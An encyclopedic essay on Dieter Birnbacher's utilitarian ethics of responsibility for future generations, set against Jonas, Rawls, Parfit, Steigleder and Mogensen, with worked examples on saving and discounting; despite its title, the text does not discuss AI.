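# Dieter Birnbacher on responsibility for future generations, and its bearing on long-term AI risk

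## The 1988 book and the debate it entered

In *Verantwortung für zukünftige Generationen* ("Responsibility for Future Generations", 1988), the German moral philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued that people alive today have duties to people in the distant future. The book belongs to future ethics (*Zukunftsethik*), the branch of ethics concerned with what present people owe to future people. Birnbacher is a utilitarian, so he judges actions by the welfare they bring about, and he includes the welfare of people who will live too late for anyone alive today to meet them.

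Birnbacher, born in Dortmund in 1946, studied philosophy, English and linguistics in Düsseldorf, Cambridge and Hamburg. His first book was on the late Wittgenstein. The Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung's *Birnbacher, Dieter* also lists a German translation of John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1976) and an edited collection on ecology and ethics (1980). The 1988 book brings together these interests in utilitarianism and ecological ethics. He also knew the policy side, having belonged to a study group on environment, society and energy at the University of Essen from 1974 to 1985, according to *Professor Dr Dieter Birnbacher*, a page of Germany's national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina. He later became professor of philosophy at Dortmund and then at Düsseldorf, where he retired in 2012.

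The Stuttgart publisher Reclam published the book in its Universal-Bibliothek, a series of small, cheap volumes. The book has 297 pages, including 24 of bibliography. Schudy (2012), introducing an interview with Birnbacher, lists translations into French (1994) and Polish (1999). Birnbacher has presented his views in English in shorter papers, including *Responsibility for Future Generations* (2009), a lecture he gave in Warsaw in October 2009.

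Daignault (1998), reviewing the French edition, *La Responsabilité envers les générations futures*, describes a book that moves from ideal norms to norms for practice. Birnbacher first asks what an ideal agent would do, someone who never acts against their own better judgement but still lacks full information about the future. He then looks for norms that real people could follow, given their actual foresight and motives. He does both because, in his view, a theory with no practical effect is useless and practical rules without a theory have no foundation. He defines a generation as everyone born within the time it takes children to become parents and parents to become grandparents. "Future generations" begin with the children already born, so the term covers duties to one's own children as well as duties to people a thousand years away, though philosophers dispute the latter.

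### Why philosophers took up the subject

People have long cared about their own descendants, but concern for unrelated people who will be born decades from now was new in the later twentieth century, according to the French article *Que devons-nous aux générations futures ?* (2006). The usual explanation is that earlier people could do little harm so far into the future. Caritas, in *Verantwortung für das Schicksal künftiger Generationen*, makes this point by remarking that Plato knew no plutonium. For most of history, human beings were too few and their tools too weak to affect the planet much, so moral questions in practice concerned neighbours.

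In 2009, Birnbacher named two developments that changed this: exponential growth in the world's population and in the use of nature, both as a source of soil, water and energy and as a dump for waste and greenhouse gases. He put most of the blame so far on the second, and on the small part of humanity that consumed the most. Nuclear power is a clear example of the problem, because the people who run a reactor get the electricity but leave radioactive waste to people over many thousands of years. Lewandowski (2010), in *Odpowiedzialność za nieistniejących?*, adds genetic engineering to the list, since it would let people alive today interfere with human nature.

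Some of these dangers are also hard to notice. In *The Ethics of Long Term Environmental Responsibility* (2011), Birnbacher distinguished environmental problems that people can see, smell and taste, such as most pollution, from abstract ones such as resource depletion and climatic change. Public anger about a smelly river may get it cleaned, but people can't smell an aquifer running down, so pressure to act on it has to come from thinking ahead.

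The main philosophical works appeared within seventeen years. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) discussed how much each generation should save for the next. John Passmore's *Man's Responsibility for Nature* followed in 1974 and Gregory Kavka's essay "The Futurity Problem" in 1978. Hans Jonas published *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* in 1979, Günther Patzig his *Ökologische Ethik* in 1983, and Derek Parfit *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. Parfit pointed out that many present choices alter who will be born, which makes it hard to say whom a bad choice has harmed. Before his 1988 book, Birnbacher had contributed to this debate with a 1977 article on Rawls and justice between generations.

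### Hans Jonas and the heuristics of fear

Jonas set the terms of the debate in Germany. Jonas (1903–1993) was a German-born philosopher who spent much of his career in New York, and his argument begins with a claim about power. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) held that all earlier ethics had assumed three things: that the human condition was fixed, that people could readily tell what was good for human beings, and that human action did not reach far. He illustrated the last assumption with the chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone* that praises man for ploughing the earth and netting the sea. In the chorus, the earth is ageless and the sea inexhaustible, so man cannot harm them and has no duty to look after them. Maxims such as "love thy neighbour" concerned people alive at the same time.

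Jonas argued that modern technology has made that picture false. Its effects spread over the whole biosphere and over long periods, and many are irreversible. They also accumulate, so each generation acts in a situation that earlier action has already altered, and past experience becomes a poor guide. Responsibility has to grow with power, and human power now extends to the natural conditions on which all later people depend.

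Jonas therefore concluded that an agent whose deeds reach a century ahead must try to find out what they will do over that time, and that "ignorance no longer provides it with an alibi." The ability to predict lags behind the ability to act, but Jonas did not think this gap excused anyone. He made recognizing one's own ignorance part of the duty, as a reason for restraint.

The 1979 book turned the argument into an imperative. Theis, in *Hans Jonas’ Ethik der Verantwortung*, renders it as the demand that the effects of our behaviour be compatible with the permanence of true life on earth. In particular, humanity's existence must never be a stake in a gamble. Jonas knew that all action involves some gambling, often with other people's interests, and he allowed that a statesman may risk a great deal to save a nation from destruction. But he ruled out risking everything for an improvement that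 people could do without, and he held that no prize could justify betting humanity's existence.

The working rule that goes with this imperative, the heuristics of fear, is that the bad forecast should outweigh the good one where forecasts conflict and the stakes are that high. Jonas reasoned that a large technical venture moves fast and may leave no time to correct mistakes, whereas natural evolution goes in small steps and can tolerate many of them. He answered the charge of alarmism by writing, "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming" (quoted in *Technology, Philosophy and Faith*, Claremont Review of Books), and argued that it would be unjust to mock those who raised the alarm because things then turned out well.

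Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas’s Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear’*, credits Jonas with the theoretical foundation of the precautionary principle, although Jonas never used that name. The most common political complaint against Jonas is that he was an eco-authoritarian, because he wondered in his book whether an ecological crisis might require a benign tyranny, or even deception of the public. Dinneen charitably reads those passages as warnings, meant to frighten readers into changing course while they can still do so freely. A more basic difficulty is that Jonas's rule of believing the worse forecast works well only where one option is plainly the dangerous one. If a country risks poverty or war by giving up a source of energy, there are bad forecasts on both sides, and the rule doesn't settle much without some estimate of how likely each is.

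Birnbacher accepted Jonas's starting point but not most of its philosophical foundation. According to Rohbeck's *Geschichtsphilosophie und Zukunftsethik* (2010), Birnbacher's 1988 book draws on Jonas for the claim that technical power now reaches far into the future and endangers the species, so ethics needs a longer horizon. Birnbacher took his solution from the utilitarians. Bentham and Mill had already judged actions by their consequences, and "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" includes the happiness of people not yet born. Jonas had based his imperative on a philosophy of nature in which every organism, by working to stay alive, shows that purposes exist in the world before any human chooses one. Birnbacher wanted premises that more people could share. He told Schudy that moral norms should be ones everyone can understand and accept, which calls for a rather narrow and elementary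 theory of value. This helps in argument, since a reader who sees no purposes in nature may still agree that suffering is bad. But it means giving up Jonas's absolute prohibition on gambling with humanity, unless adding up welfare leads to the same result.

### Optimists and pessimists about the future

In 2009 Birnbacher sorted the history of future ethics into two paradigms, which he meant as ideal types that real thinkers fit only roughly. In the optimistic paradigm, later people will be better off than we are, and our responsibility is to continue the progress that began long ago. He placed here the Enlightenment philosophers Condorcet and Kant, Marxists such as Ernst Bloch, neoclassical economists, and Rawls. In the pessimistic paradigm, later people may well be worse off, and the task is to preserve what exists and prevent disasters. Its adherents include the Malthusians, who feared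 unlimited population growth, the nineteenth-century eugenicists, who feared a decline of the gene pool, and many ecological thinkers, with Jonas as the clearest case. The eugenicists show that people can sincerely fear for later generations and be badly wrong about the danger, so anyone who uses a heuristics of fear has to allow for that kind of error.

Kant had already noticed that optimism raised a moral puzzle. Rohbeck quotes his remark that it is "strange" for earlier generations to toil only for the sake of later ones, without sharing in the happiness they prepare. Rohbeck adds that the French Enlightenment thinkers he has studied never asked living people to give up their happiness for posterity, although later critics of the idea of progress often accused them of it.

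Marx and Mill belong on both sides. They forecast progress in some respects and decline in others, which is consistent because machines can improve while soil gets worse. Marx expected the growth of productive forces to free the workers. But he also wrote in *Capital* that every advance in capitalist agriculture is an advance in exploiting the soil, and that raising fertility for a time ruins its lasting sources. His collaborator Friedrich Engels gave the example of Spanish coffee planters in Cuba, who burned the forest on the slopes. The ash fertilised one generation of very profitable trees, and then tropical rain washed the bare soil away down to the rock. Mill believed in progress too, but he campaigned for birth control and hoped that people would accept an end to economic growth well before necessity forced it on them, while culture and morals went on improving.

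In a December 2011 interview with Schudy, Birnbacher's best guess was that people will be better off than today and that material wellbeing will keep growing. He still drew a conservationist conclusion, because people care more about non-material goods as they grow richer, and unspoiled nature will by then be scarcer and more wanted. His case for protecting a forest thus depends on a guess about what later people will want, not on expecting a catastrophe. An economist who expects them to be content with substitutes will draw a different conclusion from the same growth forecast.

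### What it means to be responsible for the future

People often use "responsibility" about the past, as when they ask who was responsible for an accident. Birnbacher is concerned with the forward-looking sense, in which a person has charge of something and must see that it goes well. Responsibility in this sense always concerns the future, so he asked why "responsibility for the future" needs its own name. He gave the same answer as Jonas, that people can now influence much that they once had to accept as fate and can foresee much more of what they cause.

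He then set out three limits inherent in the concept. The first is that responsibility mainly requires action. A person who takes charge of someone has to protect, support and provide for them, which takes effort and rules out other things they could have done. Leaving someone alone is usually less demanding. The contrast is less sharp in the environmental cases, where restraint can be expensive, as when a country leaves its coal in the ground.

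The second limit on responsibility is the agent's power. People are not responsible for what circumstances put wholly beyond their influence, but Birnbacher counts even indirect, small or only partly successful influence as enough. The agent must also be able to use the influence that circumstances allow. Someone with a neurotic compulsion is less capable of responsibility than someone in full control, and people are responsible for their own character only as far as they can shape it.

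The third limit is foresight. We cannot blame people for failing to prevent what they had no way of expecting. Birnbacher made a partial exception for new technologies. Even when no one can describe a particular danger or estimate its probability, past experience with technologies that went into use after little testing is reason enough to assume some risk. An engineer who should have expected some kind of failure cannot be excused for not knowing exactly which one would occur. This exception brings Birnbacher close to Jonas, who treated ignorance as itself a reason for caution, although he does not say that we should act on the worst forecast.

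Two of these limits have loosened because technology has extended what people can affect and science has extended what they can foresee. Responsibility therefore covers more now than it did in Plato's time. The burden of acting has not shrunk correspondingly, so some critics object that future ethics is too demanding for real people.

### Becker's objection

Werner Becker raised a more radical doubt in 1989, the year after the book appeared, in an essay whose title refers to the "illusionism" of an ethics for distant people. According to Birnbacher, Becker held that responsibility cannot be separated from its original form, the special responsibilities that go with social roles in small groups, such as those of parents for their children and teachers for their pupils. Without those roles, he argued, all that is left is a relation to "abstract, homogeneous individuals" whom we do not and cannot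 know, and the responsibility becomes vague. The objection has some force, because a role fixes who must act and for whom, and it usually leaves someone in a position to complain.

Leist, in *Ökologische Ethik II*, makes a related argument more carefully. He holds that questions of justice arise only among people who have social relations with one another, and that the environmental damage we now do affects people far beyond those relations. We share no cooperation or mutual benefit with people in the more distant future, so it is doubtful whether distributive justice can apply to them at all. Leist accepts that harm is not exempt from redress just because its victims are strangers, but he thinks even compensation fits later generations poorly.

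Birnbacher accepted that roles are the prototype of responsibility but denied that responsibility is limited to them. He pointed out that we already speak of one stranger's responsibility for another, and of a statesman's responsibility for the community of nations as well as for his own country. To show that responsibility for future generations is an empty phrase, a critic would have to establish that it falls on something that cannot act, that present action has no significant long-range effects, or that those who are supposed to bear the responsibility have no influence on events. The last two claims are plainly false for the climate or the extinction of species. The first seems more plausible, since "mankind" and "the present generation" cannot act, but Birnbacher treated such phrases as shorthand for the agents with the most influence, such as the governments and leading industrialists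 of the rich countries.

This identifies the people who must act, but Becker's complaint was also about the people they act for. Birnbacher has a second argument about them, which he used against philosophers who would end our duties after two generations. We recognise duties to people we cannot identify whenever we limit a risk, because nobody knows beforehand who the victims would be. A builder who ignores the fire code wrongs whoever turns out to be in the building, and it would be odd if the wrong disappeared because the fire broke out eighty years later. Birnbacher holds that one function of morality is to take over where personal loyalty ends. If he is right, anonymity is not a problem peculiar to future ethics, and Becker could not reject duties to distant future people on that ground without also rejecting much of ordinary safety regulation. His point about complaint is harder to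 answer, since the building's tenants can sue, while people who do not yet exist can only have others speak for them.

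## What present people owe to future people

### How far the duty reaches

Birnbacher extends responsibility as far into the future as people can predict the effects of what they do. He reports that most moral philosophers agree. A minority would have us provide only for the two generations after our own, because we will never meet anyone later. Birnbacher replies that we already have duties to people we cannot identify, as the fire code illustrates. His own example is global warming, which may do its damage in our great-grandchildren's time. He sees no reason why the delay should lessen our duty to prevent it.

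A defender of the shorter limit could answer that if every generation looks after the next two, nobody needs to think about the year 2400. Steigleder's lecture on politics and the rights of later people, *Zwischen Tagespolitik und Politik für zukünftige Generationen*, partly supports this. He suspects that on most questions a policy that lastingly secures the conditions of life for today's grandparents, parents and children will also help to secure them for later people. But the two-generation rule does not cover delayed damage. If a nuclear waste store stays sealed for two hundred years and then leaks, it harms neither the children nor the grandchildren of those who built it, so under the rule the builders have done nothing wrong.

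Birnbacher counts John Rawls among the minority, although he thinks the limit conflicts with the universal character of Rawls's ideas about justice. Rawls derived his principles from what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. In 1971 he assumed that these people care about their descendants, and such care plausibly fades after a generation or two. He later replaced this assumption with a requirement that has no two-generation limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, the people choosing must now agree on a principle of saving that they would want every generation to have followed, "no matter how far back (or forward) in time".

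Birnbacher holds that the number of future generations is certainly finite, so counting all of them does not make the total of future welfare infinite. If the total were infinite, no present action could raise or lower it.

### Whether there must be future people

A duty to future people can extend a thousand years ahead and still cover only those who happen to be alive then. According to Birnbacher, Günther Patzig took this view in 1983, holding that we must provide for the needs of those who will live anyway but have no duty to make sure that anyone lives at all. On this view, it would be regrettable but not morally objectionable if humanity became sterile, as long as nobody suffered harm. Several Catholic moral theologians hold the opposite extreme, that humanity must go on reproducing even if conditions no longer allow a life worth living.

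Birnbacher's position lies between these two and follows from total utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about the greatest sum of welfare, counting everyone who will ever live. Every later life worth living adds to the sum, so its absence is a loss even if nobody exists to experience that loss. On this view, the disappearance of conscious life would be a moral disaster even if it were gentle and caused no additional harm. But if later people could expect only misery, the same reasoning would count against bringing them into existence.

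Birnbacher thinks average utilitarians, who want to raise average rather than total welfare, would answer much as Patzig did. This is only roughly right, because if future people will be better off than those before them, as Birnbacher expects, their absence would lower the average over all of history.

Patzig's condition that nobody suffers harm is also harder to meet than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's conjecture that much of what people value now depends on their expecting others to live after them. A cancer researcher or a composer might see little point in working if no one were going to be born. If he is right, people who knew that humanity was ending would lose a great deal themselves. But this reason for survival wouldn't apply to an extinction that took everyone by surprise. The total view gives a reason for survival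 in both cases, because it also counts the lives that would never begin.

### Choices that determine who is born

The phrase "those who will live anyway" is also troublesome, because almost no particular person in the distant future will exist regardless of what we do. Who is born depends on who meets whom and when they conceive, and large policies affect both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a European Commission finding that Erasmus, the EU's student exchange programme, may have led to more than a million babies. Most of them would very likely not exist without the programme.

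Suppose a government uses up a scarce resource to make its own citizens richer, and people two centuries later are poorer as a result. Under a more careful policy, different couples would have met, so these particular people would never have been born. If their lives are still worth living, it is hard to say the policy made them worse off. This is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made central to the subject. It is a problem for anyone who thinks an act can be wrong only if it is worse for somebody.

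The total view does not require a victim. Suppose the wasteful policy leads to ten billion people with a welfare of 40 each, and the careful policy to ten billion different people with 60 each. The wasteful policy is worse by 200 billion units, whoever the people are. A rival solution still requires a victim but redefines harm, so that we harm people if we cause them to exist below some decent minimum. That works for severe deprivation. But if the minimum is 30, nobody in the example falls below it, so this definition gives no reason to prefer the careful policy.

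The total view has a well-known problem, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with excellent lives, at a welfare level of 80 each, have a total welfare of 800 billion. A trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at a level of 1 each, have a total of 1,000 billion. On the total view the second world is better, and most people find that very hard to believe.

Müller-Salo (2017), in *Gerechtigkeit und Verantwortung als Paradigmen der Zukunftsethik*, accepts that such comparisons are useful for testing principles but denies that they solve practical problems, because nobody today creates whole populations or assigns them a fixed level of happiness. This is a fair point about policy, though governments do try to influence how many children people have. It helps Birnbacher only a little, because the repugnant conclusion comes from the same premise as his verdict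 on extinction, that a life worth living adds value just by existing. He could weaken that premise to avoid endorsing an enormous, drab population, but he would then have less reason to call a painless end of humanity a disaster.

### What counts as a good future

Anyone who adds up welfare has to say what it consists of. Birnbacher gives priority to a want-regarding theory of value, on which something is good if it satisfies people's own needs and preferences. On this theory, we would have no duty to save a dying species if we were convinced that later people would have no direct or indirect interest in it. Jonas held an ideal-regarding theory, on which we must also care what later people are like. On this view, their preferences should become richer through culture, or at least not sink to a lower level.

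Birnbacher chose the narrower theory to win wide agreement. He thinks every serious theory of value assumes that an experience someone finds satisfying is good, leaving aside its consequences, whereas philosophers have long disagreed about virtue, dignity, harmony and beauty. Appeals to religious authority or popular tradition persuade only people who already accept that authority or tradition.

This shows that satisfaction belongs on any list of goods, but not that it should come first. This distinction matters more between generations than between contemporaries, because present people help to form the wants of later ones. Suppose we cleared the forests and raised our descendants to be equally happy with pictures of forests. Jonas could say that they had lost something, but on a strictly want-regarding view they would have lost nothing if their satisfaction really were as great.

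### How much each generation should leave

The least demanding standard Birnbacher discusses is that each generation should pass on the stock of resources it inherited. It resembles John Locke's condition that people who take land must leave "enough, and as good" for others. Some people read the United Nations' Brundtland Report, which made "sustainable development" a political slogan, in this minimal sense.

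One fault of the standard is that it ignores population. Suppose that 100 people hold 300 units of resources, or 3 each. If they leave 300 units to 150 people, each gets only 2. The American philosopher Gregory Kavka therefore proposed in 1978 that each person, not each generation, should have as much as before. In this example, the parents would have to leave 450 units.

Birnbacher also objects that the standard takes the starting point for granted, so countries such as Japan and the Netherlands can do well on some sustainability scales partly because they had little natural capital left to lose. He objects, too, that it lets a generation refuse a small sacrifice that would bring later people a large benefit. He suggests that our descendants may think it a huge waste that we burned oil as fuel instead of using it as a raw material for chemicals.

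Applying Rawls's difference principle across time sets a similarly low standard. Rawls meant the principle for people living at the same time, where it permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. If technical progress makes each generation better off than the last, the earliest generation is the worst off and should not save for anyone. It may even leave less than it inherited, since its successors can reach the same welfare with fewer resources. Every later generation can reason the same way, so the gains from progress never build up, and humanity stays at the level of hunter-gatherers.

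Rawls saw this and adopted a separate just savings principle. Each generation must save until just institutions are secure, and after that generations only have to maintain them. Tremmel's *Convention of All Generations* (2013) describes the principle as a constraint on the difference principle, because it limits how much a society may redistribute to its own poor at the expense of the next generation's poor. The savings principle gets humanity out of the hunter-gatherer stage, but Müller-Salo points out that the early generations, who benefit least from technical progress, also have to save for successors who won't need to save anything extra.

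### Saving for the greatest sum

Utilitarians ask the most of present people. They hold that people should save whenever later people gain more welfare than the savers lose. In an example invented here, two generations are of equal size, and the welfare of each is the natural logarithm of its consumption, so an extra unit adds less welfare the more a generation already has. The earlier generation has 100 units, and each unit it saves gives the later generation 2.

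If the later generation would have *b* units anyway and the earlier one saves *s*, total welfare is ln(100 − *s*) + ln(*b* + 2*s*). The last unit saved lowers the earlier generation's welfare by 1/(100 − *s*) and raises the later one's by 2/(*b* + 2*s*). Total welfare is greatest when these amounts are equal, at *s* = (200 − *b*)/4, or when nothing is saved if *b* is 200 or more. The table compares this level of saving with the level that makes the worse-off generation as well off as possible, in the spirit of the difference principle.

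| Later generation has anyway | Saving for the greatest sum | Consumption, earlier and later | Saving for the worse off | Consumption, earlier and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37.5 | 62.5 and 125 | 16.7 | 83.3 and 83.3 |
| 100 | 25 | 75 and 150 | 0 | 100 and 100 |
| 150 | 12.5 | 87.5 and 175 | 0 | 100 and 150 |
| 200 | 0 | 100 and 200 | 0 | 100 and 200 |

If the two generations would otherwise have been equal, the earlier one gives up a quarter of what it has so that the later one can have 50% more. If the later generation would have had 150 anyway, the earlier generation still gives something up to enrich the later one, even though it is the poorer of the two. Many critics find this unfair, and Birnbacher himself calls the unfairness undeniable.

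He adds that the utilitarian demand is much easier to accept if later people will be worse off, because the sacrifice then goes toward averting disaster. The first row of the table only partly supports this. Saving 16.7 units makes the two generations equal at 83.3, and the other 20.8 units saved make the later generation richer than the earlier one.

The demand also grows with the number of people who benefit. Suppose each unit saved gives 2 units to each of ten later generations, as a lasting piece of knowledge might, and each of those generations would otherwise have 100. To produce the greatest sum, the earlier generation must save about 86 units, which leaves it with 14 and each later generation with 273.

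### What can reasonably be asked

In the 1988 book, Birnbacher accepted the inequality, writing in a passage Müller-Salo quotes that the only reasonable course for a utilitarian is to accept it as a "tragic" inevitability. In 2009 he added that the duties of earlier generations should stay within reasonable limits, because otherwise those generations will not accept them. He said we do not automatically have a duty to bring about the best outcome. He would not ask today's poorest countries to save for a more populous next generation when they already have enough problems.

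A utilitarian can defend such limits without giving up the theory. In the case where both generations start with 100, suppose people would refuse a government that asked them for 25 units but would agree to give 10. Asking for 25 would leave both generations at 100, while asking for 10 would lead to 90 and 120, a greater total. Philosophers have often argued this way. In *Normen-, Institutionen-, Motivutilitarismus*, Lumer puts excessive demands first in a list of problems with act utilitarianism, the view that each act should maximise welfare, and says that such problems led to many other utilitarian theories of duty.

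The limit is a concession to practice, though one the theory itself justifies. Saving 25 would still be best, and people should save less only because they won't agree to more. This answers the complaint that the theory is useless to real people, but not the complaint about fairness, since the limit depends on how much the earlier generation will put up with rather than how much it is right to take from them. A selfish generation would owe less than an equally rich but more generous one. Birnbacher seems willing to accept something like this, because he says that responsibility grows above all with people's moral goodwill and willingness to act.

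A utilitarian can partly explain his remark about poor countries, though it sounds more like a judgement of fairness. A unit of consumption is worth more to the poor, so where rich and poor live at the same time, less welfare is lost if the rich do the saving. This argument doesn't apply to a generation that is poor as a whole, such as one rebuilding after a war, and Birnbacher admits that the utilitarian model would require the poorest generations to save a lot.

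Müller-Salo lists the six "practice norms" that Birnbacher's book sets for real people. Under these norms, people should not endanger the existence of humanity and the higher animals, endanger a future existence worthy of human beings, or create additional irreversible risks. They should preserve and improve the resources they find, support others who pursue long-term goals, and bring up the next generation to follow the same norms. Only the duty to improve resources clearly requires more than leaving things as they were, and the list specifies neither an amount of improvement nor a rate of saving.

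Müller-Salo doubts that the utilitarian ideal supports the whole list. He grants that the norm about resources is utilitarian, but he can hardly tell the first three from Jonas's ethics. A utilitarian with great confidence in technology could reject the ban on new irreversible risks and even call for taking bigger risks in the hope of bigger gains. The ideal of the greatest sum does not settle whether Birnbacher or this optimist is right, because that depends on how reliable and beneficial technology turns out to be. Müller-Salo's objection is strong against the second and third norms but weaker against the first, since on the total view extinction forfeits all later welfare. Still, a large enough gain could in principle justify even some risk of extinction.

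### Rights as an alternative

Steigleder limits the sacrifice differently. Following the American philosopher Alan Gewirth, he starts from the claim that all human beings have equal rights to the preconditions of living as agents. The most basic of these are life and physical and mental integrity. Future people will have these rights too, and we violate their rights if we poison their water.

The economist Wilfred Beckerman and the philosopher Joanna Pasek had argued that it makes no sense to say future people have rights against us. They reasoned that people who do not exist cannot have anything, including rights, and that a right must be one that somebody can fulfil. By the time future people exist, it will be too late for us to do anything for them. In the same way, we have no right today that our ancestors should have spared some extinct animal. Steigleder accepts both premises but rejects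 the conclusion, because future people will have rights and our actions now determine whether those rights will be respected. He thinks that Beckerman and Pasek confused having a claim with making one. Future people cannot demand anything from us, but a claim can be valid even if nobody can press it.

Steigleder says that nobody may subordinate present people to the goal of a better future, since they have the same rights as future people. Suppose the preconditions of agency require 80 units in the two-generation example. If the later generation would have only 50, the earlier one owes it 15 units of saving, which raises the later generation to 80 and leaves the earlier one with 85. Maximizing the sum would have required saving 37.5 units. If the later generation would have 100 anyway, it has no claim to more. This limit doesn't depend on people's willingness to make sacrifices, so it answers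 the fairness complaint better than Birnbacher's does. However, Steigleder's principle gives no reason to improve the lives of people who already have enough, even when doing so would take little sacrifice.

Theories of rights also have difficulty with questions of population size. Steigleder argues that rights can require us to keep the population small enough that people have the preconditions of agency, but he calls the question of numbers at least a borderline case for a theory of rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that merely possible people have no right to come into existence, so if humanity stopped having children, nobody's rights would go unmet. A rights theorist who thinks that humanity should continue needs a further reason, such as Scheffler's point about what the living would lose.

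## Discounting, uncertainty and the will to act

### Four reasons for a discount rate

Total utilitarians give a unit of welfare the same weight whenever it occurs. Economists who compare costs and benefits over long periods usually discount, which means that they give later ones less weight. At a fixed yearly rate *r*, a benefit or harm of size *B* that occurs in *t* years counts today as

B / (1 + r)^t

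At a discount rate of 3% a year, a million deaths in 200 years count as about 2,700 deaths today. At 1%, they count as about 137,000. So a government choosing between 10,000 deaths now and a million in 200 years would accept the million at 3%, but the 10,000 at 1%.

One reason for discounting is interest. If €1,000 earns 3% a year after inflation, it grows to about €369,000 in 200 years, so €1,000 set aside now would cover a bill for €369,000 due then. Birnbacher accepts this reasoning for money, and for things people can exchange for money, as long as we can realistically expect the economy to yield that interest. But it doesn't follow that a death in 200 years is 369 times less bad than one today. At most, it means that money saved now could pay for a great deal of prevention later, if somebody actually saves it.

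Another reason to discount is that later people may be richer, so an extra euro would add less to their welfare. The standard formula, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1928, is r = δ + ηg, as Mogensen (2019) sets out in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*. Here *r* is the discount rate, δ is pure time preference, η measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, and *g* is the growth rate of consumption. In a dispute over climate policy, William Nordhaus set δ at 1.5%, while Nicholas Stern set it at 0.1%, purely to allow for the yearly risk of human extinction. If consumption grows by 1.5% a year and η is 1, Nordhaus's δ gives a discount rate of 3% and Stern's gives 1.6%. A loss of consumption in 200 years then counts for 1/369 of its size at Nordhaus's rate and 1/24 at Stern's.

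A utilitarian can accept the ηg part, because it concerns how much welfare a euro produces, not how much welfare matters. But someone who uses a high η should accept its other consequences. Stern and Chris Taylor pointed out in a reply to Nordhaus that if η is 3, it is worth taking money from a rich person to give to someone with a fifth of their resources, even if over 99% of it is lost on the way (quoted in Beard and Kaczmarek, *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*). Few economists who discount the future for this reason recommend redistribution on that scale. Parfit objected that some later people may be poor even if most are rich, and that it would be wrong to discount their welfare because their contemporaries are rich.

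Birnbacher also accepts discounting for uncertainty, which tends to grow further into the future. This discount can be small. At Stern's rate of 0.1% a year, the million deaths still count as about 819,000. Uncertainty alone would reduce them to 2,700 only if we thought there was one chance in 369 that they would happen. Parfit preferred to put such probabilities directly into the estimate of harm, which seems clearer because doubt does not grow at a fixed yearly rate. For example, physicists can predict the radioactivity of a barrel of waste in 200 years more confidently than anyone can predict next year's oil price.

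That leaves pure time preference, which Birnbacher rejects. He cites Adam Smith's remark that a man who expected to lose his little finger tomorrow would lie awake tonight, but would sleep soundly after the deaths of a million people he had never seen. Smith was describing human psychology, but he wanted people to correct this distortion by taking the view of an impartial observer.

### The dispute with Hare

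According to Birnbacher, the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare (1919–2002) thought time preference was worse than a bias because it breaks the rule of universalisability, which requires us to judge cases alike if they are alike in every relevant respect. Suppose a leaking waste store kills a hundred people this year and an identical leak kills a hundred in 2300. If the leaks differ only in how far away in time they are from the person judging, Hare would say that nobody can consistently call the earlier one worse.

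Birnbacher replies that a rule can refer to distance in time and still be universal. "Everyone should do more for their children than for their grandchildren" applies to every parent in every century, without singling anyone out. A rule that favoured people born in the 1970s would not be universal, because it refers to one specific generation.

Hare's own work supports this reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* credits him with separating two properties of maxims that even Kant had confused. A maxim is universal if it refers to no individuals, and it is general to the extent that it covers a wide class of cases. "Always give true evidence on oath" is less general than "always tell the truth", but just as universal. The rule about children and grandchildren is likewise universal despite its narrower scope.

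Hare's later theory, however, offers a stronger argument. It holds that anyone who says "ought" must prescribe for every position they might occupy, and give equal weight to the preferences of the people in each. Someone who discounts would have to accept discounting even if they were the distant descendant living beside the leaking store. Hare thus derives impartiality from the meaning of moral words, whereas Birnbacher treats it as a separate principle and argues that only judgements made from an impartial point of view have a chance of winning everyone's assent.

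Hare and Birnbacher both condemn pure time preference, but defenders of the preference can answer Birnbacher's objection more easily. Hare's objection is that they misuse the word "ought", while Birnbacher's is that they understand the word but are partial. They can reply to Birnbacher that some partiality is allowed, since hardly anyone thinks it is wrong for parents to be partial to their own children.

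### Discounting for kinship

Mogensen develops this answer. The next generation consists of our children, nieces and nephews, and ordinary morality lets us care more about them than about strangers. It allows a weaker partiality towards grandchildren, and a still weaker one towards more distant descendants. We may therefore give each generation's welfare somewhat less weight than that of the generation before it. This doesn't imply that later people have a lower moral status, just as my neighbours don't matter less than my family even though I may save my family first.

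Parfit objected in 1984 that special relationships make no difference when it comes to inflicting grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. Many people would divert a runaway trolley from five strangers towards one, but would have much stronger reasons not to if the one were their own child. The example answers only part of the objection, because the parent refuses to kill their own child to save others. A generation that leaves dangerous waste behind is more like a parent who poisons a stranger's well to save money for the family.

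Parfit also pointed out that we owe something even to strangers, and that our own descendants should not count for less than strangers do. Mogensen accepts this. A discount rate of 1.5% would reduce a descendant's weight to 1/1,710 after 500 years. Mogensen argues that we could accept that only if we also preferred a gain for one of us to the same gain for each of 1,710 strangers alive today, which would take "an excessive degree of clan loyalty". Mogensen thinks the weight should never drop below about 1/500, so a million deaths would count as at least about 2,000, however late they occurred. At a constant discount rate of 3%, a million deaths 500 years from now would count as less than one death today.

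Kinship also seems to give no reason to discount the welfare of other people's descendants. Much of the damage from climate change will fall on poor countries, whose present and future inhabitants are equally strangers to most voters in rich ones. Mogensen replies that climate policy is a decision for everyone now alive as a group, and that all future people will be descendants of this group. In an analogy, two mothers can rescue two of three drowning people, their two children and a stranger, but only by working together. They should save their children, although neither mother has a reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the stranger. Mogensen leaves open whether humanity can have reasons as a group in this way. A single government choosing its own discount rate could not easily rely on this argument.

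Mogensen concludes that discounting for kinship is morally acceptable, but that it would not spare present people from large sacrifices. The welfare of an enormous future population could outweigh that of present people even if it were counted at 1/500 of its full weight. The argument therefore supports a limited pure time preference, but not the constant rates that economists normally use.

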